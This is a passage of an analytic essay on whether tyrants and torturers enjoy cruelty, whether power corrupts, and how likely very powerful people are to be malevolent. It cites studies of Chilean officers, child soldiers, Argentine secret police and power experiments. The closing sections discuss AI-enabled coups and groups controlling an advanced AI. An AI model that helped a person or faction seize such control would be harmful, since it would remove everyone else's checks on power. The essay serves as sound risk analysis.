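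The most damning stories about Stalin come from his enemies. Trotsky wrote that Stalin had once told Kamenev and another colleague that nothing was sweeter than to choose a victim, take revenge and go to bed. Trotsky heard this from Kamenev, and both men had lost power struggles with Stalin. Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who later defected, wrote that Stalin's chief bodyguard, Karl Pauker, acted out Zinoviev's last moments at a dinner in 1936, and that Stalin laughed until he could take no more. Orlov was in Spain at the time. Both stories are consistent with what Stalin wrote on the drawing, but neither would be convincing alone.

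The evidence that Hitler enjoyed watching suffering is thin, although he was responsible for more deaths than almost anyone in history. People usually cite the film of the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in July 1944. In popular accounts, he watched it repeatedly. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that he saw photographs of the hanged men on Hitler's table and that he himself stayed away from a showing of the film. Hitler's air force adjutant, Nicolaus von Below, wrote that Hitler took little interest in the photographs. Both men had served Hitler loyally and wrote long afterwards, so neither is an ideal witness. There is also no record that Hitler ever visited a death camp.

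In July 1979, days after he became president, Saddam Hussein called a party meeting, which was filmed, and announced that he had discovered a plot. An official read out names while Saddam smoked a cigar, and guards led more than sixty men from the hall. At one point Saddam wiped his eyes. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, and Saddam made other party members join the firing squads. He then sent copies of the film to party branches.

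Nearly everything in the film of Saddam Hussein's purge served a purpose, though many viewers see a sadist in it. The purge removed possible rivals, serving in the firing squads made the survivors accomplices, and showing the film intimidated everyone else. Saddam may have enjoyed it too, but a private recording would be better evidence of that. In 2003, American forces captured more than two thousand hours of recordings of his meetings, so researchers could check how he talked about suffering when he had no public to frighten. Those recordings are a better place to start than stories such as the one that his regime fed prisoners into a plastic shredder, which circulated widely before the invasion but has never had solid support.

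Of the three, Stalin seems the most likely to have enjoyed other people's suffering, but the evidence is mainly one cruel joke and some hostile gossip.

### The officers convicted in Chile

Researchers have tested some of the men who carried out such orders. In 1995 Chile built a prison for men convicted of human rights crimes under Augusto Pinochet, the general who ruled from 1973 to 1990. *Psychopathy and crimes against humanity* (Hare, Rocuant-Salinas and colleagues, 2022) reports PCL-R scores for 101 of the 120 inmates. All but one had served in the army or the police, and 65 were commissioned officers, including 20 generals and brigadier generals. Most of their convictions were for murder or kidnapping. Their average age was 71 when the researchers interviewed them in 2016.

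The team compared them with ordinary male prisoners and with men over 50 from the community. In the table below, the scores for the parts of psychopathy are averages per item, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| PCL-R result | Human rights offenders (101) | Ordinary prisoners (209) | Community men (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 40 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| Manipulation and self-importance | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
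| Callousness and lack of remorse | 1.64 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Impulsive lifestyle | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| Antisocial conduct | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Share scoring 27 or more | 7% | 21% | 0% |

The human rights offenders were thus about as psychopathic overall as ordinary prisoners, but they were colder and more manipulative and had less history of general misconduct. Partly for this reason, few of them had very high total scores. At most seven of the 101 could have reached 30, the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

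Average scores rose with rank, from 19.1 among junior ranks to 21.4 among majors and colonels and 23.7 among the 20 generals and brigadier generals. Ten men, all generals or brigadier generals, received the maximum score on every item for manipulation and callousness. About 16 of the 101 men did not show this cold and manipulative pattern, and they came from the lower ranks.

According to Hare and colleagues, the head of Pinochet's secret police, Manuel Contreras, picked officers who already had a reputation for ruthlessness. This is the best available evidence that repressive regimes promote callous men, as Hayek argued. Violent organisations do not always follow this pattern. The same paper cites an Italian study in which low- and middle-ranking members of the Mafia scored lower on psychopathy than other men with similar convictions.

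The Chilean scores may be too high because the raters knew what the men had done. Many of the men said they had saved the country from communism, and almost none expressed guilt. A rater will count that as a lack of remorse, but a man who sincerely believed he had saved the country would say the same. Half of the senior officers also received the maximum score on all eight items, which seems suspicious because only one of the 209 ordinary prisoners did. A second rater scored 15 of the men and largely agreed with the first, but she held a senior post at the prison and knew their crimes too.

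The study also lacks the most useful comparison group: officers who served under Pinochet and never faced charges. The team asked to recruit such men, but the authorities refused. Without them, it is unclear how much colder the convicted men were than other Chilean officers of their generation.

The PCL-R has no item for enjoying other people's pain, and the team did not have permission to use a sadism questionnaire. A man can get the maximum score for callousness because he felt nothing while his victims suffered, so a high score does not show that he enjoyed their pain.

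### Fighters who come to enjoy violence

Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and their colleagues at the University of Konstanz have used a questionnaire to ask former fighters whether they enjoy violence, including whether it is satisfying to make an opponent suffer. They use the term "appetitive aggression" for violence that a person finds exciting even when it brings no other benefit.

According to *Growing up in armed groups*, child soldiers said that violence frightened them at first, then came to seem normal, and eventually excited them. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* compares former child soldiers in northern Uganda with young people whom the rebels had not abducted. Both groups found violence somewhat appealing, the former soldiers more so. In both groups, the only significant predictor of this appeal was how many violent crimes a person had committed.

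Two later studies found a similar link. For *Combat high or traumatic stress*, Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015) interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in eastern Congo. Those who had committed more violence tended to find it more appealing, but did not have more symptoms of trauma. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* reports the same pattern among former fighters in Burundi.

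These studies suggest that people can learn to enjoy violence, but they cannot prove it, because the researchers questioned the fighters only after the war. People who already liked violence may have committed more of it. The fighters described changing gradually, which supports the idea that they learned to enjoy violence, although someone who feels ashamed may prefer to say that the war changed him.

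The psychologist Roy Baumeister has suggested how people might learn to enjoy hurting others. After a strong unpleasant reaction, the body tends to produce a pleasant one that restores its balance. A man who hurts a prisoner for the first time may feel sick, and then relieved. If he does it often, the sickness fades and the pleasant reaction grows, much as parachute jumpers move from terror to exhilaration. Baumeister thinks that guilt stops most people from reaching this point.

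Enjoying combat is also different from enjoying cruelty. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, argues that most combatants have felt a thrill in fighting and that it is not a sign of mental illness. One soldier it quotes compares the feeling to his first deer hunt. He might have been excited by danger, skill or victory and still have hated to see a prisoner beaten. Because the questionnaire combines these pleasures, fighters' high scores do not show that sadism is common among them.

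### Torturers and killers without unusual personalities

Other research has found little abnormal in people who committed atrocities, including the 1995 study by Eric Zillmer and colleagues of Nazi leaders' inkblot tests, mentioned earlier. The psychologist Molly Harrower had already mixed some of these Nuremberg records with those of clergymen and psychiatric patients, and experts could not pick out the Nazis. But many of the defendants had desk jobs, so their records are a poor guide to the men who did the killing.

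Mika Haritos-Fatouros studied the military police who tortured prisoners under the Greek dictatorship of 1967 to 1974, using testimony from their trials and interviews with 16 former military policemen. The torturers were conscripts whom the army had chosen for their strength, obedience and anticommunist families. Instructors first beat and humiliated the recruits, then had them guard prisoners, watch beatings, join in group beatings and finally torture prisoners themselves. Those who cooperated got extra leave and the prospect of a good job.

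Haritos-Fatouros found no sign that the men had been cruel or disturbed before they joined. This suggests that training can turn fairly ordinary conscripts into torturers, though 16 men who agreed to talk about their past may not be typical. Some torturers also suffer from what they do. In her later study with Martha Huggins and Philip Zimbardo, Brazilian secret policemen reported insomnia, fear and depression.

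The historian Christopher Browning examined Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans who shot some 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland. Before their first massacre, in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent eventually avoided shooting. A minority became eager killers, and most did what the battalion asked of them. Browning emphasised conformity in explaining why men took part, since a man who refused left the horrible work to his comrades.

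Browning relied on what the men told West German investigators in the 1960s, when they had a strong reason to hide any enjoyment. By then, prosecutors could generally charge Nazi killings only as murder, and a lust for killing was one of the motives that made a killing murder. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records, gave less weight to their self-serving testimony and argued that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. Even if he is right, someone can kill willingly out of hatred without enjoying the victim's pain.

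### Careers in Argentina's secret police

Ambition may explain why some people take such work. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, argue that many secret policemen are trying to rescue a failing career, rather than acting out of sadism, fanaticism or compulsion. An officer near the bottom of his class has little hope of promotion and may soon have to retire. If he does dirty work that his better-qualified rivals avoid, he can prove his loyalty and stay in the army.

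Scharpf and Gläßel studied the records of 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, which organised kidnapping, torture and murder under the military regime. A typical infantry officer had a 2.5 per cent chance of joining the battalion if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9 per cent chance if he graduated at the bottom. Members stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than similar officers who never joined. The battalion also tended to put its weakest graduates in the department that did the kidnapping.

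These findings fit the career explanation well, but they don't rule out a role for personality. More than nine in ten of the officers at the bottom of their class never joined the battalion, and callousness may help explain which ones did. Class rank also depended partly on an officer's disciplinary record, so impulsive or aggressive cadets may have ranked lower. Scharpf and Gläßel had no data on personality and inferred the officers' motives from their careers.

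DW connects this research with Hannah Arendt's view that the Nazi organiser Adolf Eichmann was a typical bureaucrat who cared little about ideology. Eichmann is a doubtful example, because in interviews recorded in Argentina in 1957 he regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. Career ambition, hatred and habit can all influence the same man, so explaining how he got the job does not settle whether he enjoyed it.

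### How common sadism is at each level of command

Baumeister thinks that only a small minority of the people who do the torturing and killing are real sadists, perhaps about 5 per cent, though this is an informed guess based on scattered accounts. Survivors might well think the share is much higher, because sadists do more than their share of the harm. If, for example, 5 per cent of guards are sadists and each commits ten times as many needless cruelties as any other guard, the sadists commit about a third of the total.

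The share who enjoy the work could also grow over time. If the research on appetitive aggression is right, a unit that has tortured people for five years will contain more men who like it than it did at the start, even if it never recruited a sadist. Transfers and desertions by those who hate the work would also raise the share. Baumeister's figure may therefore be about right for new recruits and too low for experienced torturers.

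The Chilean study suggests unusual callousness among senior officers but gives no estimate of sadism. A general has less contact with victims than an interrogator does, so a sadist would have some reason to prefer the interrogator's job. But few people could stop a general from visiting the cells whenever he liked.

There is no reliable estimate of the percentage of rulers who are sadistic. Historians have studied the most notorious rulers most closely, and even for them the evidence that they enjoyed cruelty is mostly ambiguous or second-hand. This is partly because a ruler can keep his pleasures private and punish anyone who talks about them.

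## Whether power itself makes people darker

Experiments suggest that people behave more selfishly when they have power over others. There is much less evidence that power changes their personality, and a study that followed managers for 22 years gives the idea only mixed support. If it does, the change might resemble one that former child soldiers described to researchers, in which violence frightened them at first and excited them later. A minister who once worried about the people his decisions hurt may hardly think of them after ten years of flattery and obedience.

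### Selecting, corrupting and revealing

Suppose psychologists test a hundred deputy managers for dark traits and retest them after twenty have become directors. If companies select people with darker traits but power doesn't change them, the twenty will already score higher than the others on the first test, and the gap will stay about the same after their promotion. If power alone makes people's traits darker, the two groups will start with similar scores and a gap will appear afterwards. If both happen, the twenty will start with higher scores and the gap will widen.

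Power could also reveal traits that people already had. A deputy who despises his staff may be polite to them because they could complain to his boss, then start shouting at them once he is the boss. If power mainly reveals character, gaining it should make callous people behave worse but not kind people, whereas if it corrupts, most people should behave worse.

The most influential psychological theory of power, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003, fits the idea that power reveals character better than the idea that it corrupts. They argue that powerful people have more access to money, praise and other rewards, and less reason to fear punishment, so they pay more attention to what they want and less to what others might think. People with little power are more cautious because they have to watch the reactions of those above them. On this theory,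 power reduces inhibition, so people act more on their own wishes and less in response to social pressure.

In an often-cited experiment, researchers gave a plate of cookies to groups of three students, with one student in charge of each group. The student in charge was more likely to take a second cookie and to chew with an open mouth. The experiment is weak evidence because it comes from an unpublished 1998 manuscript.

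### Thinking about power

Power seems to make people more likely to act, for better or worse. In *From power to action* (2003), Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee found that people prompted to feel powerful were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan in the room. Such people were also more likely to act in a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, whether acting helped the group or harmed it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis, concludes that power usually makes people feel entitled but does not always have bad results, and that the results may depend on the person's character.

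DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this with 173 working adults and 102 students. They first measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. Some of the students then wrote about a time when they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Next, each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning a prize, but if the group took too much, nobody would win.

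Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. If this result is right, power makes people more selfish when their moral identity is weak and less selfish when it is strong.

However, power priming experiments like this one, in which people think about power but don't actually have any, have a poor replication record. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a well-known one with more than two thousand people at twenty universities and online. The original had found that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but the replication found practically no effect. The replication did not test moral identity, but the moral identity study had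 only 102 students, which is very few for showing that power affects two kinds of people in opposite ways. People who have just written about being powerful may also guess what the experimenter expects of them.

### Giving people power over money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided priming by giving Swiss business students real power over other students' pay. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one decision. A leader could keep the default split, share more equally, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to his followers. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. The table gives the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option:

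| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but leaders whose values never changed could have produced the same results. Three followers share the loss of 60 points, so each loses only 20, which may seem more acceptable. The fourth option also triples the gain, and some people who wouldn't cheat others for 50 points will do it for 150. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the smaller losses, but reply that real corruption often works this way too, since an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer.

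Their second experiment had 168 leaders, who made fifteen decisions in three stages and earned an average of $59. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader would do. About 97 per cent rejected the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. All leaders then began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders gained two more, and in the third they also gained the fourth option.

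Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose a selfish option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not gain power. But most of the increase came in the third stage, when leaders gained the more lucrative option. The estimated probability that a leader would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when he gained followers, which could be due to chance, and then to 39 per cent in the third stage. The larger temptation may therefore explain much of the effect.

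Leaders who scored high on honesty were less selfish at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. This result conflicts with the finding on moral identity and probably deserves more weight, because the power and the money were real, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest protective effect. The effect of power was also more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone, but the researchers did not measure the leaders' dark traits.

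Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used a similar game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* and found that leaders with more followers showed less principled moral reasoning. If this result holds up, power can change how people think about right and wrong, at least during an experiment.

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test of whether power raises a dark trait, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*. They told some people they would be the boss of a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate the others and divide the money. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. While waiting for the task, which never took place, people answered a narcissism questionnaire according to how they felt at that moment. The researchers analysed answers from 192 people.

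The bosses scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on entitlement and exploitativeness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was nearly half a standard deviation among people with high testosterone for their sex, and there was no gap among those with low testosterone, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (p = .091). A similar test for willingness to misuse power was barely significant (p = .039). The other parts of narcissism did not change.

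These results only partially support Bendahan's finding on testosterone, because the two teams defined "high" differently. Mead and colleagues compared each person with others of the same sex. Bendahan and colleagues reject this method because it equates a woman whose testosterone is high for a woman with a man whose testosterone is high for a man. In any case, feeling entitled while waiting to be a boss for an hour is closer to a mood than to a lasting trait.

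### Who volunteers for a prison

For many people, the most famous evidence that power corrupts is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners, and within days some guards were humiliating the prisoners. Zimbardo blamed the situation because the students he had recruited were apparently ordinary.

Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, suspected that Zimbardo's recruits were not so ordinary. They recruited some students for "a psychological study of prison life", using almost the same newspaper advertisement as Zimbardo, and others with an advertisement that left out "of prison life". Those who volunteered for the prison study scored higher on traits including aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy and altruism.

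Zimbardo assigned the roles at random, so self-selection cannot explain why the guards behaved so differently from the prisoners. But it may explain why the guards were so cruel, if a more typical group of young men would have been gentler. Jarrett reports that Carnahan and McFarland think people who volunteer for such a study may also weaken one another's restraint, so a group of them could behave worse than any of them would alone.

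However, the advertisement offered prison life rather than authority, and a volunteer might have ended up as a prisoner. Many students in the later study had presumably heard of Zimbardo's experiment, so the words "prison life" may have attracted different people than they did in 1971. The original experiment is poor evidence for either side, because material in its archive shows that Zimbardo's team encouraged the guards to act tough.

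### Managers over 22 years

Wille, Hofmans and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the corporate ladder and within-person changes in narcissism*, measured the same people before and after they became managers. In 1994, 934 Belgian students about to graduate took a personality questionnaire. About 360 took it again at around age 37, and 224 of those took it a third time at around 44. The researchers estimated narcissism from 13 narrow parts of the Big Five traits. Six of these are parts of agreeableness, such as altruism and modesty, where low scores count toward narcissism, so the measure covers the malevolent side of narcissism better than many questionnaires do.

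Narcissism did not change on average, but it increased in some people and decreased in others. Students who were more narcissistic at 22 rose somewhat further in their careers (r = .17). Over the 22 years, people who rose further also tended to become more narcissistic (r = .35). This could be because power changes people or because people who become more narcissistic win more promotions.

To find out which came first, Wille and colleagues looked at how narcissism changed over the seven years after age 37. It grew less in people who had already reached high positions than in others, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This counts against a vicious circle in which each success makes a manager more narcissistic, and that narcissism brings further success.

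The Belgian study does not rule out an earlier effect. The first interval between measurements lasted 15 years, and a manager whom promotion had changed at 30 might have changed little after 37. Other research, on Americans from young adulthood to middle age, found that narcissism generally declines, but that its leadership component declines less among supervisors. Few people in the Belgian study probably had much power by political standards, and even senior managers usually have someone above them.

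Close elections would give a clearer answer, because candidates who barely win should be much like those who barely lose. Researchers could test candidates' personalities before the vote and again four years later. If scores four years apart correlate at about .7, about 200 narrow winners and 200 narrow losers would be enough to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The study seems feasible in Denmark, where more than half of municipal politicians answered the personality survey described earlier.

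### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, has argued that high office can cause a personality disorder. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described "hubris syndrome" and listed 14 signs of it, such as contempt for advice, use of the royal "we", and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A leader has the syndrome, by their criteria, if he or she shows at least three signs, including at least one of the five they consider unique to it. The signs appear after the leader has held power for some time, and usually fade after the leader loses it. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, and concluded that a few, including David Lloyd George and Margaret Thatcher, had developed the syndrome.

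The two men drew up the list of signs and applied it themselves, knowing how each leader's career had ended. Owen had also been one of Thatcher's opponents in Parliament. They had no personality scores from before or after the leaders' time in office. Three signs out of 14 is a low threshold, and some of the signs are visible only in powerful people, because nobody records whether an accountant, for example, is sure that history will vindicate him.

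Leaders may also become overconfident without any change in personality. When a prime minister has been in office for ten years, the ministers who used to contradict her may have resigned or lost their jobs, so she hears mostly good news. She could then make reckless decisions, as anyone with bad information might. Hubris also differs from malevolence, since an overconfident leader may still care about the people she harms.

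### Corrupt surroundings

People's surroundings may affect their dark traits whether or not they have power. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality*, compared scores on D, the common core of the dark traits, with levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years before the personality survey. The data covered nearly 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 144,576 people in the 50 American states. People from places with worse conditions tended to have higher D scores. University of Copenhagen (2025) gives Indonesia and Mexico as examples of countries with higher scores, and Denmark and New Zealand as countries with lower ones.

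BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* reports that Zettler calls the correlation small. One explanation is that people who grow up where cheats prosper learn to see exploitation as normal. The 20-year gap does not establish this, because countries that were corrupt in one decade were usually corrupt earlier too, and dark personalities may have helped keep them corrupt. People who fill in personality questionnaires online may also be less typical of Indonesians than of Danes.

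If the effect is real, it could lead to more dark leaders by increasing the number of dark people before anyone competes for power. If bad conditions raised a population's average level of dark traits by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share of people above a high cut-off would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. The pool of such people who might seek office would then be about half as large again.

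Corruption also seems to affect who wants to work for the state, since a dishonest person has more to gain from a job in which he can take bribes. In 2017 Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated more in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues later found that in Denmark, where the government is far less corrupt, the more honest students preferred public service.

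Organisations may have similar effects on a smaller scale. *Human Me Sources or Human We Sources* (2025) argues that companies' personnel practices can stimulate or suppress narcissism in their leaders. For example, a firm that ranks its managers against one another every year might stimulate it, though this is an argument rather than a finding.

### Why heritability does not settle the question

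Dark traits are partly heritable, but power could still change the people who hold it. In a 2008 twin study, Philip Vernon and colleagues attributed roughly 60 per cent of the differences between people in narcissism and psychopathy to genes, and about 30 per cent of those in Machiavellianism. Such estimates apply to differences within the population studied, and hardly anyone in a twin study has held great power. If high office made one person in a million two standard deviations more callous, it would raise the variance of callousness by about four millionths. No twin study could detect that, even though the effect on each ruler would be very large.

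Genes can also affect people's traits by affecting their careers. If inherited boldness helps someone win office, and holding office then makes them callous, a twin study would count some of that callousness as genetic.

### How much seeking, winning and changing contribute

Most of the gap in narcissism between leaders and other people probably exists before the leaders reach the top. Biographers' descriptions of American presidents before they took office already put them well above the norm. Many of these men had been governors, senators or generals by then, so earlier power may have contributed. Seeking power is harder to separate from winning it, because outgoing people seem both to want to lead and to impress others, and most studies of who becomes a leader measure the two together.

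Among ordinary managers, change after promotion is probably the smallest of the three contributions. Power seems to affect people's behaviour more than their personality, and even that effect may come partly from greater temptation.

The balance could be different for dictators than for Belgian managers. Dictators can order executions, and the research on former fighters suggests that repeated violence may change how people feel about it. Nobody has measured a ruler's callousness before and after he gained the power to have people killed.

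## From trait frequencies to the chance that a very powerful person is malevolent

An estimate of how likely the next very powerful person is to be malevolent has to start from how common malevolence is and how people come to power. The chance is probably a few per cent for an elected leader. It could be much higher for a leader who takes power through a violent struggle, but that estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions.

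### The two essays on malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are rare but often rise to power, and that they would be most dangerous with advanced technology. They worry especially about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, because it might allow a dictator to rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain him.

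They say only that people with elevated dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. The studies they cite support this only modestly, since Babiak's estimate for managers rests on eight people and Post mostly profiled notorious rulers.

*What is malevolence?* prefers the 4.5 per cent estimate for psychopathy in the general population to the PCL-R's 1.2 per cent, because the most dangerous leaders may never be convicted of the crimes the checklist counts. It also reports that about 3 per cent of people who take the D questionnaire on its creators' website score at least 4 out of 5, which roughly means they agree with the dark statements. More than two million people have taken the test, but they chose to do so and may not be typical.

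The same essay cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students, on a scale from 1 to 5. This gap is large, and it conflicts with the Danish finding that candidates describe themselves as more honest than the public. But the students' scores come from a separate study, and the candidates answered only six statements, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

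In another study it cites, 1,526 German adults answered questions twice, two years apart. Those who sought admiration more were somewhat more likely to be supervising other people the second time, but those high in narcissistic rivalry were not. This is further evidence that the less malevolent side of narcissism is the one that helps people rise.

*Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says it isn't clear how large this problem is compared with others.

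### From a cut-off to a probability

Suppose we call the most callous and exploitative 1 per cent of adults malevolent. A ruler chosen by lottery from all adults would then have a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent. For other rulers, we must adjust this figure for how they gained power. If malevolence correlates at .07 with success and one person in a million gets the job, the chance rises to 2.4 per cent under the selection model described earlier.

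The choice of cut-off matters as much as the route to power. With the same correlation, the chance would be about 6 per cent if we called the top 3 per cent of people malevolent, and 9 per cent if we used the top 4.5 per cent. If we used the top 0.27 per cent, the strictest estimate of how common psychopathy is, the chance would be 0.7 per cent. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore give estimates that differ twelvefold because they chose different cut-offs.

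Measurement error widens the range further. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of 91 German and Hungarian leaders whose ratings of their own psychopathy correlated at only .26 with their subordinates' ratings. If both ratings are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each correlates at about .5 with the leader's actual psychopathy. A true correlation of .14 between psychopathy and success would then be measured as .07 in a study that used either one. At a correlation of .14, the chance that the one-in-a-million leader is malevolent would be 5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent at .07.

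### Three routes to power

The table applies these steps to three kinds of leader.

| | Elected head of government | Founder who cannot be removed | Winner of a violent succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off and base rate | Top 1% (chosen) | Top 1% (chosen) | Top 1% (chosen) |
| How selective the route is | One in a million (assumed) | One in a million (assumed) | Contenders must betray allies twice (assumed) |
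| How much malevolence helps | Correlation of −.04 to .11 (measured in former students) | Correlation of −.06 to .21 (measured in working adults) | 90% of malevolent contenders go through with each betrayal, against 10–50% of others (assumed) |
| Chance of malevolence | 0.6–3.7% | 0.4–9% | 3–45% |
| Allowance for error | Correlation doubled (partly measured) | Correlation doubled, up to .30 (assumed) | Character may not affect who wins (assumed) |
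| Final range | 0.3–10% | 0.2–19% | 1–45% |

For the elected leader, the table takes its correlations from the margin of error around Anderson's finding that disagreeable students later gained hardly any more power than others. Those students mostly became ordinary professionals, so the table assumes that being disagreeable helps people gain power in politics about as much as it did in those careers. A reasonable single guess is that an elected head of government has a 2 or 3 per cent chance of being malevolent.

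For the founder, the lower correlation comes from Leung's comparison of narcissism in entrepreneurs and employees, and the higher one comes from Akhtar's survey, which linked callousness to business activity. Doubling the higher figure would imply that nearly 40 per cent of such founders are malevolent. That seems too high, because respondents reported their own callousness and success, and callous people may exaggerate their success. The table therefore stops at .30.

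The founder's range also assumes that nobody removes malevolent founders later, which is realistic if they hold special shares. The range leaves out risk-taking, which could matter more than anything in the table. If malevolent founders do no better on average than other founders but their results are 20 per cent more spread out, about 27 per cent of the one-in-a-million founders would be malevolent. Nobody has measured whether their results are more spread out.

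For the violent succession, every input except the cut-off is a guess about how many ordinary people would betray their allies. The lower end of the final range allows for contests in which the army backs one side regardless of what the contenders are like.

All these ranges are for leaders about whom we know only how they gained power. If ten former colleagues independently describe a founder as cruel, or as unusually kind, their testimony should count for much more than the table.

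### One controller or ten

Power may belong to a group rather than one person. Althaus and Baumann mention proposals in which feedback from humans, who could be a jury or a parliament, guides an increasingly capable AI system. If each of ten controllers has an independent 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one is malevolent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Whether ten controllers are eight times as dangerous as one depends on how they make decisions. If they decide by majority vote, malevolent members can impose their wishes only if there are at least six of them, and the chance of that is about three in a million. If any member can act alone, for example by giving orders to an army of robots, the relevant figure is 40 per cent. If decisions must be unanimous, a single malevolent member can't impose anything but can block decisions until the others give him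 what he wants.

A malevolent member may also push the others aside, as Stalin did in the Politburo. Suppose a malevolent person gains sole control in a quarter of the groups of ten that include one. The chance of ending up with a malevolent sole ruler is then 10 per cent, twice as high as if one person had been in charge from the start. Sharing power is therefore safer only if the group can stop its members from seizing all of it.

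The controllers' chances of being malevolent are also unlikely to be independent. They may have risen through the same organisation, or one may have appointed the rest. Suppose that in one group out of ten, each member has a 41 per cent chance of being malevolent, while each member of the other nine groups has a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent. Compared with the independent case, the chance that a group has at least one malevolent member falls from 40 to 19 per cent, but the chance of a malevolent majority rises from about three in a million to nearly 2 per cent. A committee of one leader's friends may therefore offer much less protection than its size suggests.

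### High scores and the wish to harm

A ruler in the top 1 per cent for callousness may be indifferent to other people's suffering rather than want it, and he could leave most people alone if he gained nothing by hurting them. No study gives the share of leaders above that cut-off who want others to suffer. If we assume it is one in five, an elected leader with a 2.4 per cent chance of being above the cut-off has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being above it and wanting others to suffer.

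But people below the cut-off can also want others to suffer. In the large international survey that *What is malevolence?* analyses, 21 per cent of people said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two. In a 2021 German survey, about 12 per cent agreed that they take revenge when someone seriously wrongs them. Most of these people are presumably kind to their friends and harmless to strangers, but some might behave very badly if they had absolute power over their enemies.

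Cut-offs on existing scales may also miss some of the most dangerous people. *Reimagining malevolence*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these scales find the most visibly harmful people, who are not necessarily the most harmful. Many psychopathy scales count impulsiveness, but a patient psychopath may do more damage in the long run. On the PCL-R, someone with the maximum score on all eight items for manipulation and callousness, and zero on everything else, would score only 16, below the usual cut-off of 30. Althaus and Baumann think such a person is probably more dangerous than one who is also impulsive.

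### Who might seize power next

Past dictators may be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey him, but AI systems could replace them. The people most likely to seize power this way are leaders of the projects building the most advanced AI, heads of state and military officials.

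If this is right, the next dictator might not need to survive a violent struggle inside a party or an army. He could already hold power as a founder or an elected president, so the first two columns of the table would be a better starting point than the third. However, the need for supporters may also have kept some people out of power. A man no general would trust could not stage a coup in the past, but he might be able to with machines that obey only him.

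Holding a powerful position is also different from using it to seize more power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that the relevant people are those who would actually take over, and he expects many of them to have dark traits. Suppose that 3 per cent of people in a position to seize power are malevolent. If they are ten times as likely as the others to try, and equally likely to succeed, nearly a quarter of those who seize power will be malevolent. If they are only twice as likely to try, the share will be about 6 per cent.

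The true ratio is unknown and probably depends on the opportunity. Forethought suggests leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear chance to do so. If the chance were good enough, many leaders who had never planned a coup might take it, perhaps because they feared a rival would do so first. The people who seized power would then be more like leaders in general. But if a coup were difficult and bloody, mostly ruthless people would attempt it.

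### Ruling without rivals

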